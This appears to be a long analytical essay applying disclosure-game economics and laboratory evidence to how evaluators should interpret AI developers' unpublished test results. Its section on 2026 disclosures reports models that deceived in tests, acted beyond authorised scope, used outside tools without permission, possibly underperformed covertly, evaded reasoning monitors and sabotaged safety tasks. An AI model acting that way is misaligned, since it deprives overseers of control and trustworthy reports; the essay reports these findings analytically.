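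Ali and colleagues show that such games can support, at least approximately, any pair of average payoffs that the sender could have produced by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information. Their result requires a worst-case type for every message, so it does not cover the two-audience example, but it does cover a developer seeking insurance. If only one company were willing to insure the developer, and the developer showed that company its evaluation results, it could expect a premium that left it barely better off than without cover. If it refused to show them, it might be doing what every developer does, in which case the refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1, or the refusal might be evidence of a very bad result. To know which, the evaluator would have to see how other developers treat the insurer.

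Partial reports can be just as hard to interpret when the reader has only a few possible responses. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information*, product quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 100. A buyer buys nothing if she expects quality below 50, the basic product if she expects at least 50 but less than 75, and the product with an add-on if she expects 75 or more. The seller earns 0, 0.5 or 1, respectively. In the seller's best equilibrium, one vague statement covers products between about 31 and 69, which average 50. Another covers products between 25 and 31 and those above 69, which together average 75. Some products sold with the add-on are therefore worse than every product sold without it. An evaluator who hears that a model is in a developer's top category should ask for the criteria before assuming that every model in that category beat every model in the one below.

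### Unfavourable findings that developers published in 2026

Developers sometimes publish results that seem likely to hurt them. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model also showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors and used outside tools and services without asking permission. Jain's statement, as quoted, contained no scores, so it was a partial report that revealed the direction of the results but not their size.

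OpenAI had already published unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra, which it did release. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. Transformer quotes an admission that OpenAI would probably fail to catch the model if it covertly underperformed on tests. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes more than 25 pages to monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK's AISI.

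In November, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. It also included an outside evaluation by Sequitur Research, which found large improvements in biological capability where OpenAI's own tests had found little change.

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that Anthropic offered Mythos only to approved organisations. Most readers of the card therefore could not use the model.

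Reputation may explain some of these disclosures. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi gave OpenAI "kudos" for admitting that the model had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Admissions can also make good results more credible. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers have more reason to believe the 0% if OpenAI also publishes tests on which the new model did worse.

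A developer may also disclose results out of a sense of duty or because a rule requires it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) says that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. But a rule requiring the pause may not have required OpenAI to announce it. California's transparency law could explain parts of the system cards for released models, but not the statement about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release.

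Some alarming findings may be good marketing. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench next to the model's results in mathematics and computer use. Reaching the Critical threshold did not keep GPT-6.1 Terra from a wide release either. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI sells it at half the price of its predecessor and suggests using it to process invoices. Marketing is a much weaker explanation for the statement about GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. (Jain did mention one selling point, that the model was less lazy than earlier ones.)

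A developer may also publish because it expects the news to come out anyway. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* reports that OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. By then, refusing to comment could have led readers to imagine something worse. Employees may also leak information, especially when they disagree with the company. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked.

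An admission that pleases one audience can provoke another. OpenAI had been calling for the whole industry to slow down, and an account of its own model's failures supports that position. But Engadget also reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and challenged Altman to support the request if he meant what he had said.

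### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions about which findings a developer will publish, and they justify different conclusions when it later stays silent.

| Explanation | Unfavourable findings it predicts | What later silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | All kinds, including findings that no outsider knew about | No bad finding, or one too damaging for candour to offset |
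| Duty | Those that a rule covers, when the rule requires them | No such finding, or a breach of the rule; little about results outside the rule |
| Marketing | High dangerous capability, but not deception or failed safeguards | Low capability |
| Expected leaks | Those that outsiders or many employees already know about | Possibly a bad result, if few people know about the test |

Timing provides some evidence. Suppose an evaluator considers reputation and expected leaks equally likely explanations for the GPT-6.1 Astra statement. If a developer worried about leaks would wait for a press report 80% of the time, and one building a reputation for candour 40% of the time, then the statement coming after the newspaper report makes the leak explanation twice as likely as the reputation one. These percentages are invented, and the gap between them may be too wide, because OpenAI was about to hold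 its developer day and may have had its own announcement ready when the newspaper published.

Results that emerge later through lawsuits, investigations or former employees would be better evidence. If they show that a developer published its bad results even when no rule required it and hardly anyone knew about the tests, reputation becomes the more plausible motive. If most of the bad results it kept private came from tests that few people knew about, it becomes more plausible that the developer published the others because it expected them to leak. An evaluator can test for duty by comparing what the developer reports just inside a rule's scope with what it reports just outside it, and for marketing by checking whether it publishes low scores on dangerous-capability tests as readily as high ones.

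The answers also help to estimate *a* in the two-audience example. In that example, only investor-seeking developers report a high result, so one such report would show which kind the developer is. Reporting rules make this inference less certain. Suppose *a* starts at one half, and a law causes a quarter of regulator-fearing developers with high results to report them. After one report of a high result, *a* falls to 0.2. If the developer is then silent about its next model, there is about a 16% probability that the new model's capability is high, assuming that it does not depend on the previous model's capability.

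An evaluator who applied this to OpenAI would take the advertised ExploitBench score as a reason to lower *a*. But that score dates from early September, before the disclosures about government websites and the Florida petition, and regulators may matter more to OpenAI now.

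## Adjusting for a developer that does not maximise a utility function

In the disclosure game, the evaluator derives the developer's reporting rule from its payoffs. If the developer does not maximise a utility function, its silence can still be informative, but the evaluator has to find the reporting rule in some other way.

Suppose a developer doesn't want to hide anything. Its software posts every test result automatically unless it crashes, which it does on half of failed runs, because they produce longer logs, and on only 5% of passes. Silence is therefore 10 times as likely after a failure as after a pass, which raises a 20% prior probability of failure to 71%. (These numbers and those below are invented unless a source is named.) An evaluator would need to know something about the software to work this out, because the developer's incentives wouldn't reveal it.

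An evaluator of a real developer has to ask who signs off on a report, which rules the developer follows, what it does by default and how carefully it makes decisions. The answers can greatly change the likelihood ratio.

### Groups in which several people can block a report

A report usually reflects on more than one person. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) models a team whose joint outcome reveals a value for each member. Every member recommends reporting or concealing the outcome, and a deliberation rule turns the recommendations into one decision. If the team reports the outcome, each member gets the value it reveals; otherwise, each gets the value that an outside observer expects of them given the team's silence. Members recommend as if the decision depended on them alone, so each favours a report when their own value is above the observer's expectation.

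Full disclosure is always an equilibrium in this model. It is the only possible outcome if and only if every member can disclose alone, provided that the members' values are not perfectly correlated. (If they are, the members always agree and the team behaves like one person.) The observer can blame any silence on a member who can publish alone, just as with the single developer in the unravelling argument, but it is harder to blame a member whose colleagues can block the report.

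For example, let a report contain two scores, one that reflects on the head of safeguards and one that reflects on the head of product. The scores are independent, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and either person can veto the report. Each uses the veto when their own score is below P, which is the same for both. The report then appears with probability (1 − P)², and each score in it averages (1 + P)/2. The evaluator's estimates have to average 0.5, as they did beforehand:

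*1/2 = (1 − P)² × (1 + P)/2 + [1 − (1 − P)²] × P*

Multiplying out gives P(P² − 3P + 1) = 0. One solution is P = 0, which is full disclosure. The other is P = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, and in that equilibrium the pair withholds 62% of reports.

In 76% of the withheld reports, only one of the two scores is below 0.38. The developer may withhold an excellent safeguards score because the product score was poor. For either score, silence is about 2.2 times as likely when the score is below 0.5 as when it is above, so silence raises the probability of a score below 0.5 from 50% to 69%.

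For the head of safeguards, the colleague's veto has the same effect as a missing result. The colleague blocks the report 38% of the time for reasons unrelated to the safeguards score, and putting u = 0.38 into the missing-result formula again gives P = 0.38. Onuchic and Ramos note the resemblance to Dye's model, in which the observer also does not know why no evidence appeared.

Each person in this example maximises a utility function, but the two together do not necessarily act as if they maximise one. They publish scores of 0.4 and 0.4 but withhold scores of 0.9 and 0.3. An executive who cared about the sum of the two estimates would gain far more from publishing 0.9 and 0.3 than from publishing 0.4 and 0.4.

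Small changes to the deliberation rule matter. The table shows the equilibrium with the most silence for several rules, assuming scores are independent and evenly spread.

| Deliberation rule | Silence belief P about each score | Reports withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two people can publish alone | 0 | none |
| If the two disagree, the one in favour prevails 90% of the time | 0.21 | 8% |
| If the two disagree, the one in favour prevails half the time | 0.33 | 33% |
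| Either of two people can veto | 0.38 | 62% |
| Any of three people can veto | 0.46 | 84% |
| Any of five people can veto | 0.49 | 97% |

A developer's refusal to report results provides almost no evidence about any particular score if its legal, security, policy, product and safety departments can each veto publication and each worries about a different score. The refusal is much stronger evidence if they all worry about the same score, because they then agree about when to hide it.

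The evaluator may also need to draw different conclusions about different people at the developer. If the head of safeguards alone decides whether to report, the evaluator can infer from silence that the safeguards score is the worst possible, by ordinary unravelling, but can infer nothing about an independent product score. Onuchic and Ramos find more generally that when a team member has more influence over the decision, the observer thinks less of that member after silence.

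Under a mutual veto, the equilibrium with vetoed reports, where P is 0.38, is more credible than the one with full disclosure. The full-disclosure equilibrium requires the evaluator to assume the worst about every member after an unexpected silence. Onuchic and Ramos find that the members' recommendations and the deliberation rule can justify this belief only if disclosure takes less consensus than concealment, whereas a mutual veto requires more consensus for disclosure.

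Organisations write such rules down. Onuchic and Ramos quote the 2017–18 rules of several US Senate committees. The Special Committee on Aging printed findings only if a majority approved. The Commerce Committee broadcast hearings only if its chairman and its senior minority member both agreed. On the Ethics Committee, either the chairman or the vice-chairman could decide to release a report. An AI developer could describe its sign-off procedure without revealing any score.

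A developer that lets many people veto publication did not necessarily adopt that rule to hide bad results. Onuchic and Ramos find that when most of the benefit of a person's work goes to colleagues, requiring consensus can motivate people better than letting anyone publish, because someone who shirks may receive extra blame for the team's silence. When people mostly benefit from their own work, letting anyone publish gives the stronger incentive.

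A group that votes, such as three executives choosing between a full report, a summary and silence, may not have a consistent ranking of its options. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

| Executive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full report | Summary | Silence |
| B | Summary | Silence | Full report |
| C | Silence | Full report | Summary |

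A majority of the executives prefers a full report to a summary, a summary to silence, and silence to a full report. If they vote first between the full report and the summary, and then between the winner and silence, they choose silence. If they vote first between the summary and silence, and then between the winner and the full report, they publish the full report. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because they form a cycle. If neither the executives' rankings nor the order of the votes depends on the evaluation result, their silence is not evidence about that result.

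### Fixed refusal policies and duties

Some developers may never report certain kinds of results, whatever the numbers are. They may regard confidentiality as a duty, or a past decision may have become a rule that nobody reconsiders. The evaluator usually can't be sure that a developer has such a policy.

Let w be the probability that the developer never reports this class of result, and assume that otherwise it reports passes and hides failures. The developer is then always silent after a failure, and is silent after a pass with probability w. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/w in favour of failure.

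| Probability w of a fixed refusal policy | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of failure after silence, from 20% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 22% |

A developer that says "we never share these figures" therefore has a real excuse for its silence, if the evaluator believes it. The evaluator can check the claim against past reports. If the developer has published even one pass in the same class, it does not follow a strict policy of silence. If it withheld a result that later turned out to be a pass, that is strong evidence for the policy, because a developer that hides only failures would have reported the pass. A withheld failure is not evidence either way, since both kinds of developer would have withheld it.

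A long record of silence gives the evaluator some information even if the old results never become public. If each model independently had a 20% chance of failing, then starting from w = 0.5, one silence raises the probability of a fixed policy to 83% and three raise it to 99%. A fourth silence would then barely change the evaluator's opinion of the fourth model. This reasoning doesn't hold if a developer's failures are correlated. For example, a company whose safeguards have a lasting flaw might fail the same test with all four models and hide every result.

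The evaluator should also check when the developer announced the policy and how it defined the class of results the policy covers. A rule against publishing internal cyberattack scores is more convincing if the developer stated it before running the test. If the developer published last year's scores and announced the rule only this year, the rule may be a response to this year's result.

Google's refusal to forecast its earnings met this test. The company had said in the filing for its 2004 share offering that it would not give guidance to analysts. According to Techdirt's *Analysts Pushing Google To Be A Bit More Forthcoming* (2006), analysts then misjudged its earnings, which showed that Google had kept its promise. Techdirt expected the analysts to press for more information but thought Google was unlikely to give in.

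But a developer that maximises a utility function can follow such a policy too. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) studies a sender who may have nothing to disclose and who deals with receivers repeatedly. The sender can gain by hiding good news as well as bad, because a reputation for reticence makes receivers less suspicious when it discloses nothing at other times. Grubb applies the model to Google's earnings guidance and to Tony Blair, who as British prime minister would not discuss his son's vaccinations during a scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

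People inside companies often describe the same motive as a fear of precedent. They worry that if the developer reports this result, the next tester will expect the next one. A two-model example shows when this fear is reasonable. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, each model fails with probability 20%, and the second model matters twice as much to the developer as the first. Half of developers have a fixed refusal policy, and the other half maximise a utility function.

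Suppose every developer is silent about the first model. The evaluator's estimate stays at 0.8, so a maximiser with a pass could gain 0.2 by reporting it. The report would also prove that the developer has no fixed policy. If its second model then failed, silence would give it an estimate of 0, when it could have had 0.67 by keeping its reputation. The expected loss is 20% × 0.67 × 2, or about 0.27, which is more than the gain, so the maximiser hides a perfectly good result. (If the two models mattered equally, the loss would be only 0.13 and the maximiser would report.)

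In this example, silence about the first model has a likelihood ratio of 1 and silence about the second has a ratio of 2, although the developer behaves the same way both times. An evaluator who took the first silence as proof that the developer was following a duty would trust the second too much. A maximiser benefits most from a reputation for reticence when an important model has failed, so a clean record on minor models gives limited reassurance about a flagship.

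### Silence when the developer cannot rank its options

Standard decision theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options a decision-maker either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Robert Aumann criticised this assumption in 1962. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) drops it for decisions whose probabilities nobody knows. A decision-maker in this theory has a set of probability estimates and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every estimate in the set. If some estimates favour the first option and some the second, the theory does not rank the two options.

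Bewley then adds an assumption of inertia, under which people stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. He says inertia is compatible with rationality but does not follow from it. The assumption fits a request for an unpublished score well, because the request gives the developer a new option and refusing means carrying on as before.

Suppose that publishing a score might provoke a lawsuit costing the developer 0.5. Its lawyers put the probability between 10% and 40%, and nobody can narrow the range, so the expected cost of reporting is between 0.05 and 0.2. If silence is the status quo, the developer reports only when reporting is better under every estimate, which requires its result to exceed P by more than 0.2. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fixed-cost formula gives a P of 0.2, and 40% of developers stay silent.

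Now suppose publication is the status quo, perhaps because the developer has issued a report with every earlier model. The developer then stays silent only if silence is better under every estimate, which requires a result below P + 0.05. P is then 0.05, and only 10% of developers stay silent.

The two developers have the same results, lawyers and preferences, but the evaluator should expect a score of 0.2 from one and 0.05 from the other. A developer that usually publishes but withholds its results gives the evaluator more reason to worry than one that has never published. If the evaluator does not know the default, or the developer has no inertia and chooses arbitrarily when it cannot rank the options, P can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2.

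Pessimism alone would not produce this difference. Bewley contrasts his theory with one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a decision-maker judges each option by the probability estimate least favourable to it. A developer that decided this way would count reporting as a loss of 0.2 whichever option was the default.

An evaluator might also mistake inertia for near-indifference. A nearly indifferent developer should agree to report if the evaluator offers a small concession, such as an extra week to prepare the figures. An inert one can turn down the extra week even if it has no firm preference for silence, because the concession is too small to make reporting better under every estimate. (A developer that strongly prefers silence would refuse as well, so the offer can rule out indifference without proving inertia.)

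### Mistakes and limited foresight

A developer may know what it wants and still choose badly. *Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, describes players who usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, while everyone's beliefs remain correct on average. In the common logit version, a developer with result x reports with probability

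*1 / (1 + e^(−λ(x − P)))*

where x − P is what it gains by reporting and λ, called the precision, measures how reliably it responds to that gain. When λ is zero, it reports half the time whatever the result is. As λ rises, costly mistakes become rare, although mistakes that cost almost nothing remain common.

A good result counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and both are equally likely. The evaluator looks for a value of P that equals the share of good results among silent developers.

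| Precision λ | Silence after a bad result | Silence after a good result | P | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 59% | 35% | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 61% | 17% | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.7% | 0.01 | 72 |

With a precision of 2, the developer mistakenly hides one in six good results, but silence still raises the probability of a bad result from 50% to 78%. At a precision of 5, silence is already very strong evidence of a bad result.

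The column for bad results is less convincing. At every precision in the table, between 39% and 50% of developers with bad results report them. When P is close to zero, a developer with a bad result loses almost nothing by reporting it, so the formula gives a probability of reporting close to one half. A real company would probably have other reasons not to publish a failure, and an evaluator who used this model would have to lower the payoff from reporting to account for them.

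*Level-k* reasoning describes another limitation, in which players think through only a few steps of an argument and assume that others stop one step earlier. In the test with five equally likely scores from 1 to 5, a level-1 developer expects the evaluator to treat silence as an average score of 3, so it reports only a 4 or a 5. A level-2 developer realises that this lowers the average score of silent developers to 2, so it reports a 3 as well. A level-3 developer also reports a 2. If 40% of developers are at level 1, 40% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, the silent ones average about 1.7, compared with 1 under full unravelling.

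The evaluator here makes no mistake, so this average comes from the developers' limited foresight. Readers may also be naive, but that is a separate problem. Silence still rules out a 4 or a 5, because a developer needs hardly any foresight to see that it should report either result.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) found signs of this pattern in a laboratory labour market where workers could pay to reveal their productivity. Workers revealed it less often than theory predicts, and the shortfall was largest among those with low productivity, as level-k reasoning implies. A later paper by the same researchers reports that players who needed more steps of reasoning were less likely to reveal. *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, an earlier version of the 2015 study, found that level-k reasoning and quantal response both predict too little revelation.

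Level-k reasoning predicts that developers with middling results will often stay silent and that none will report the worst result, whereas quantal response predicts some silence at every score and some published failures. If a developer publishes an embarrassing score for no apparent reason, an evaluator should therefore give more weight to random mistakes than to a lack of foresight as the explanation.

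### Why hidden costs can represent any behaviour

An economist might object that all these developers do maximise a utility function. The inert developer behaves as if reporting lowered its payoff by 0.2. The developer with a fixed policy behaves as if reporting lowered its payoff by more than any result could raise it. The pair with mutual vetoes makes the same choices as one executive who cares only about the lower of the two estimates.

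The objection is mathematically correct. A developer that maximises utility can reproduce any reporting rule exactly if its disclosure costs are chosen to fit. At each result, the cost is prohibitively high with the probability of silence that the rule specifies, and otherwise negative enough that the developer always reports. The random-cost equation allows such costs, and Bertomeu and colleagues describe their approach as a "revealed preference representation", in which any friction that affects a manager's willingness to disclose enters the payoff as a hidden random cost.

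But costs chosen this way could equally have reproduced the opposite behaviour. A theory that allows every cost allows every likelihood ratio from zero to infinity, so an evaluator can't use it to interpret a refusal. Bewley makes the philosophical version of this point, arguing that "all behaviour reveals a preference" is close to a definition, unlike the empirical claim that people serve their preferences when they have them. It implies that people do what they want even when threatened with violence.

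Theories of mistakes have the same weakness. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that quantal response can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the unobserved errors. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) accepts that data can contradict the original theory only if its errors are restricted. The table above contains definite predictions only because the logit formula, with a single λ for all results, restricts the errors in this way.

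Adding restrictions turns a representation of behaviour into a theory. Bertomeu and colleagues could estimate costs from earnings forecasts once they assumed that the costs were normally distributed and unrelated to the news. Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, ask when sticking with the status quo is compatible with fully rational choice, and they state conditions that observed choices can violate. In their account, a decision-maker keeps her current choice as long as no rival theory fits past cases as well as the theory that this choice is best.

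An evaluator's choice of theory matters most when something changes, because two theories that fit the same past refusals to report results can differ in what they predict the developer will do next.

| Developer | Hidden cost that fits its behaviour | Change that would separate it from a developer with an ordinary fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with vetoes | Prohibitive for one whenever the other has a score below P | Ask each person separately for their own score; both may now report |
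| Fixed refusal policy | Prohibitive with probability w | Allow redactions that make reporting cheaper; the developer still refuses |
| Silence by default | 0.2 | Make publication routine; many more results appear |
| Random mistakes, λ = 2 | Random, averaging zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 | Ask again; a developer with a good result will probably report it this time |

The last row holds only if the developer makes a fresh decision each time. If the developer's cost stays the same between requests, a second request will get the same answer as the first.

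Onuchic and Ramos give a technical reason to keep groups separate, which is that, in general, no choice of preferences turns their team problem into the problem of one sender who cares about the observer's opinion of several qualities. In the veto example, an executive who cares about the lower of the two estimates can stand in for the team because the two people are in identical positions. For less symmetrical teams, the hidden costs would have to encode who had blocked whom, and describing the deliberation rule would be simpler.

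### Whether competition selects maximisers

A better defence of the assumption that developers maximise utility relies on competition rather than anybody's psychology. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that economists could analyse firms without supposing that managers know how to maximise profit. Firms try things, copy one another and sometimes get lucky. Those that make profits survive, so the survivors may look as if they had calculated correctly. On this view, an AI developer that kept hiding good results would lose customers to one that reported them.

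The argument needs strong selection and enough time. Suppose developers with half the market follow a reporting rule that makes them grow 1% more per model release than the others. After 20 releases, their share is only 55%. If the advantage were 10% per release, their share would be 87%. The effect of a missing safety score on growth is more likely to be close to 1% than 10%, since customers also choose models by price, speed and ability. Investors can also keep an unprofitable developer alive for years, and there are few frontier developers for selection to act on.

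Selection also acts on whole companies, so a developer with a poor disclosure policy may thrive because of its engineers or its chips, and competitors may copy the policy along with everything else. If the research on teams is right, a veto rule could even help a company survive by improving effort, although it leads the company to withhold reports that a single maximiser would publish. Alchian claimed only that successful firms do better than their actual rivals. If every developer stays silent, none can lose out to a rival that discloses more.

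His argument is strongest for results that buyers see, understand and act on repeatedly. An evaluator can reasonably assume that a developer comes close to maximising profit when it decides whether to report a coding score that drives sales. Few buyers ask for the result of an internal test of whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring, so in that case the evaluator should rely much less on what a profit-maximising developer would do.

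### Bounds when the reporting rule is unknown

Sometimes the evaluator cannot tell whether a developer is silent because of a veto, a duty, a habit or a mistake. The econometrician Charles Manski has developed methods for such cases since the late 1980s. The analyst first works out every conclusion that the available data allow without assuming why the rest are missing, and then adds assumptions one at a time.

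Suppose 40% of developers report a test result and 5% of those results are failures, so 2% of all developers are known to have failed. The overall failure rate is then between 2%, if none of the silent developers failed, and 62%, if all of them did. From these data alone, the failure rate among silent developers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

An evaluator with a separate estimate of the overall failure rate can put tighter bounds on the share of silent developers whose models failed. If 20% of all models fail and 60% of developers are silent, that share is at most one third, even if every failure is among the silent developers. If 90% are silent, the share must lie between 11% and 22%. The lower limit is 11% because the 10% of developers who reported can account for at most half of the failures, so at least half must be among the silent.

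The same reasoning gives limits on P. If results are evenly spread from 0 to 1, P is lowest when the silent developers are exactly those with the worst results and highest when they are those with the best. The evaluator can narrow this range by assuming that better results are never more likely than worse ones to stay private.

| Share of developers silent | P under any reporting rule | P if better results are never more likely to stay private |
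|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 62% | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.475 to 0.50 |

The mutual-veto example, with 62% silence and a P of 0.38, falls inside the narrower range for its row. At 95% silence, roughly the rate that SemiAnalysis found among Chinese releases, the reason for silence makes almost no difference to the average. These limits describe silent developers as a group, so they apply to a particular developer only if the evaluator has no information that sets it apart. They are also only as accurate as the estimate of how all the results are spread.

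The extra assumption also needs justification. It is reasonable for a developer that fears embarrassment, but not for one that guards its best results as trade secrets. Fixed policies satisfy it because they treat all results alike. The logit formula and the veto example also satisfy it.

An evaluator can put limits on the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio for a single refusal. Suppose the developer withholds failing results between 80% and 100% of the time and passing results between 30% and 80% of the time. The ratio is then between 0.8/0.8 = 1 and 1/0.3 = 3.3, and a 20% prior probability of failure becomes between 20% and 45%.

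Learning how often developers publish passes narrows this range more than learning how often they publish failures. If the evaluator learns that developers keep at least 60% of passes private, the upper limit falls from 45% to 29%. Learning that they never publish a failure raises the lower limit only from 20% to 24%.

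## Setting the numbers from experiments and field data

To measure a reporting rule instead of assuming one, an evaluator has to count how often good and bad results each go unreported. This requires access to the unreported results, which experimenters have in a laboratory. In the field, researchers need either a product that outsiders can test or a regulator that holds every result.

### The five-number game with 324 subjects

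Jin and colleagues ran their game at Harvard with 324 subjects, who each played 45 rounds. In each round, a sender could show or withhold a secret number from 1 to 5. The design guaranteed the first five premises of the unravelling proof, but not that receivers would draw the inference or that senders would expect them to.

The subjects played in three groups. One group kept the same roles throughout and got no feedback after each round. A second group switched roles at random, also without feedback. The third switched roles and saw the true number after every round.

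| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
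| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Across all three groups, senders reported 11.0% of the 1s, 44.5% of the 2s, just over 80% of the 3s and more than 90% of the 4s and 5s. Under full unravelling they would have reported every number above 1.

Bayes' rule turns these rates into a belief about a silent sender. In the group with fixed roles, the probabilities of silence at the five numbers were 89%, 58%, 18.2%, 5.5% and 3.2%. Dividing each by their sum gives a 51% chance that a silent sender has a 1, 33% for a 2, 10% for a 3, 3% for a 4 and 2% for a 5. The average is 1.71. (The true average in the table is slightly higher because the computer did not draw every number equally often.)

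An evaluator who relied on the unravelling result would have been certain that every silent sender had a 1, and would have been wrong about half of them. One who ignored the silence would have guessed 3 and been much further off on average. The actual receivers guessed 2.24, which is too high but well below 3.

If results of 1 and 2 count as bad, senders in this group stayed silent after 73.5% of bad results and 9.0% of good ones, so the likelihood ratio of silence is about 8. In the other two groups it is about 6 and 8. But if only a 1 counts as bad, the ratio in the first group falls to about 4, because many senders stayed silent after a 2, which now counts as a good result. A measured ratio therefore applies only to the threshold used to measure it.

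Most of the senders who hid a 2 were acting sensibly. After the last round, senders with fixed roles estimated that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average after silence, which was almost exactly right. A sender who expects a guess of 2.27 does better to withhold a 2 and report a 3. Unravelling stopped there mainly because receivers guessed too high after silence and senders expected them to.

### Cursed receivers and receivers who assume the worst

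Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin gave a name to this kind of generosity in 2005. A player is "cursed" if she knows how often other players take an action but underestimates how much the action depends on their private information. A fully cursed receiver in the Harvard game might know that senders stay silent in about a third of rounds. But she would think that they do so equally often whatever their number is, so silence would tell her nothing and she would guess 3. A partly cursed receiver is in between:

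*belief after silence = χ × belief before + (1 − χ) × correct belief after silence*

The weight χ (chi) is 0 for a receiver who reasons correctly and 1 for a fully cursed one. If the prior belief is 3 and the correct belief is 1.73, a guess of 2.24 implies a χ of about 0.4. The same calculation for the group with feedback gives about 0.16.

These two figures were calculated as if cursedness caused the whole error. When Jin and colleagues also allowed for receivers who guessed at random or who did not want to leave the sender with too little money, they could narrow the weight on naive beliefs only to between 4% and 59% with fixed roles and between 0.1% and 14% with feedback. Most individual estimates were close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.4 probably describes a mixture of naive and sophisticated people better than it describes a typical person.

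Partial cursedness greatly weakens the inference from silence. In the Harvard game, the probability of a 1 or a 2 is 40% before the sender acts and should rise to 85% after silence. A receiver with a χ of 0.4 would raise it only to 67%, as if the likelihood ratio were 3 instead of 8.

The error persisted when Jin and colleagues changed the conditions. Receivers did about as badly in an extra task that paid ten times as much. In a version with ten possible numbers, receivers guessed 3.4 after silence when the true average was 2.6. When the game was run with 212 subjects at New York University, they guessed 2.08 when the true average was 1.63.

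Receivers learned from seeing the true number after each round. In the last 15 rounds, those with feedback guessed 1.50 on average, against a true average of 1.46. Those with fixed roles and no feedback guessed 2.18, against a true average of 1.59. Statistics about senders were less useful. In an early summary on VoxEU, the researchers wrote that receivers guessed better once they knew how often senders had reported each number, but the 2018 version of the study found no significant effect. Subjects who had played without feedback guessed 2.13 before they saw these statistics and 2.17 afterwards, while the true average was about 1.6.

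This is discouraging for evaluators of AI models, who seldom find out what a silent developer was hiding. They could underestimate the significance of silence for years without noticing.

Assuming the worst is the opposite error, and it lost fewer points in this game. A receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess, 20 fewer for a guess off by 1, and about 53 fewer for a guess off by 2. Against the senders with fixed roles, guesses after silence would have earned the following averages.

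| Guess after every silence | Average points |
|---|---|
| 1, the worst case | 92 |
| 1.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 94 |
| 2.5 | 86 |
| 3, as if silence meant nothing | 75 |

Jin and colleagues calculate that the best guess would have been about 1.62 if receivers could have entered any number. Receivers would have lost about 3 points per silence by assuming the worst, and about 21 by ignoring the silence. This difference depends on both the senders' behavior and the payment rule. If senders had kept good results private more often, or if the rule had heavily penalized guessing too low, assuming the worst could have led to the larger loss.

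### Discussion, context and the choice between AI systems

Other experiments have come closer to full unravelling. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey, in which buyers bid for assets whose quality the seller could reveal. Both the prices and the quality of the unrevealed assets unravelled. The Harvard game used a single receiver instead of an auction because bidding can introduce other errors.

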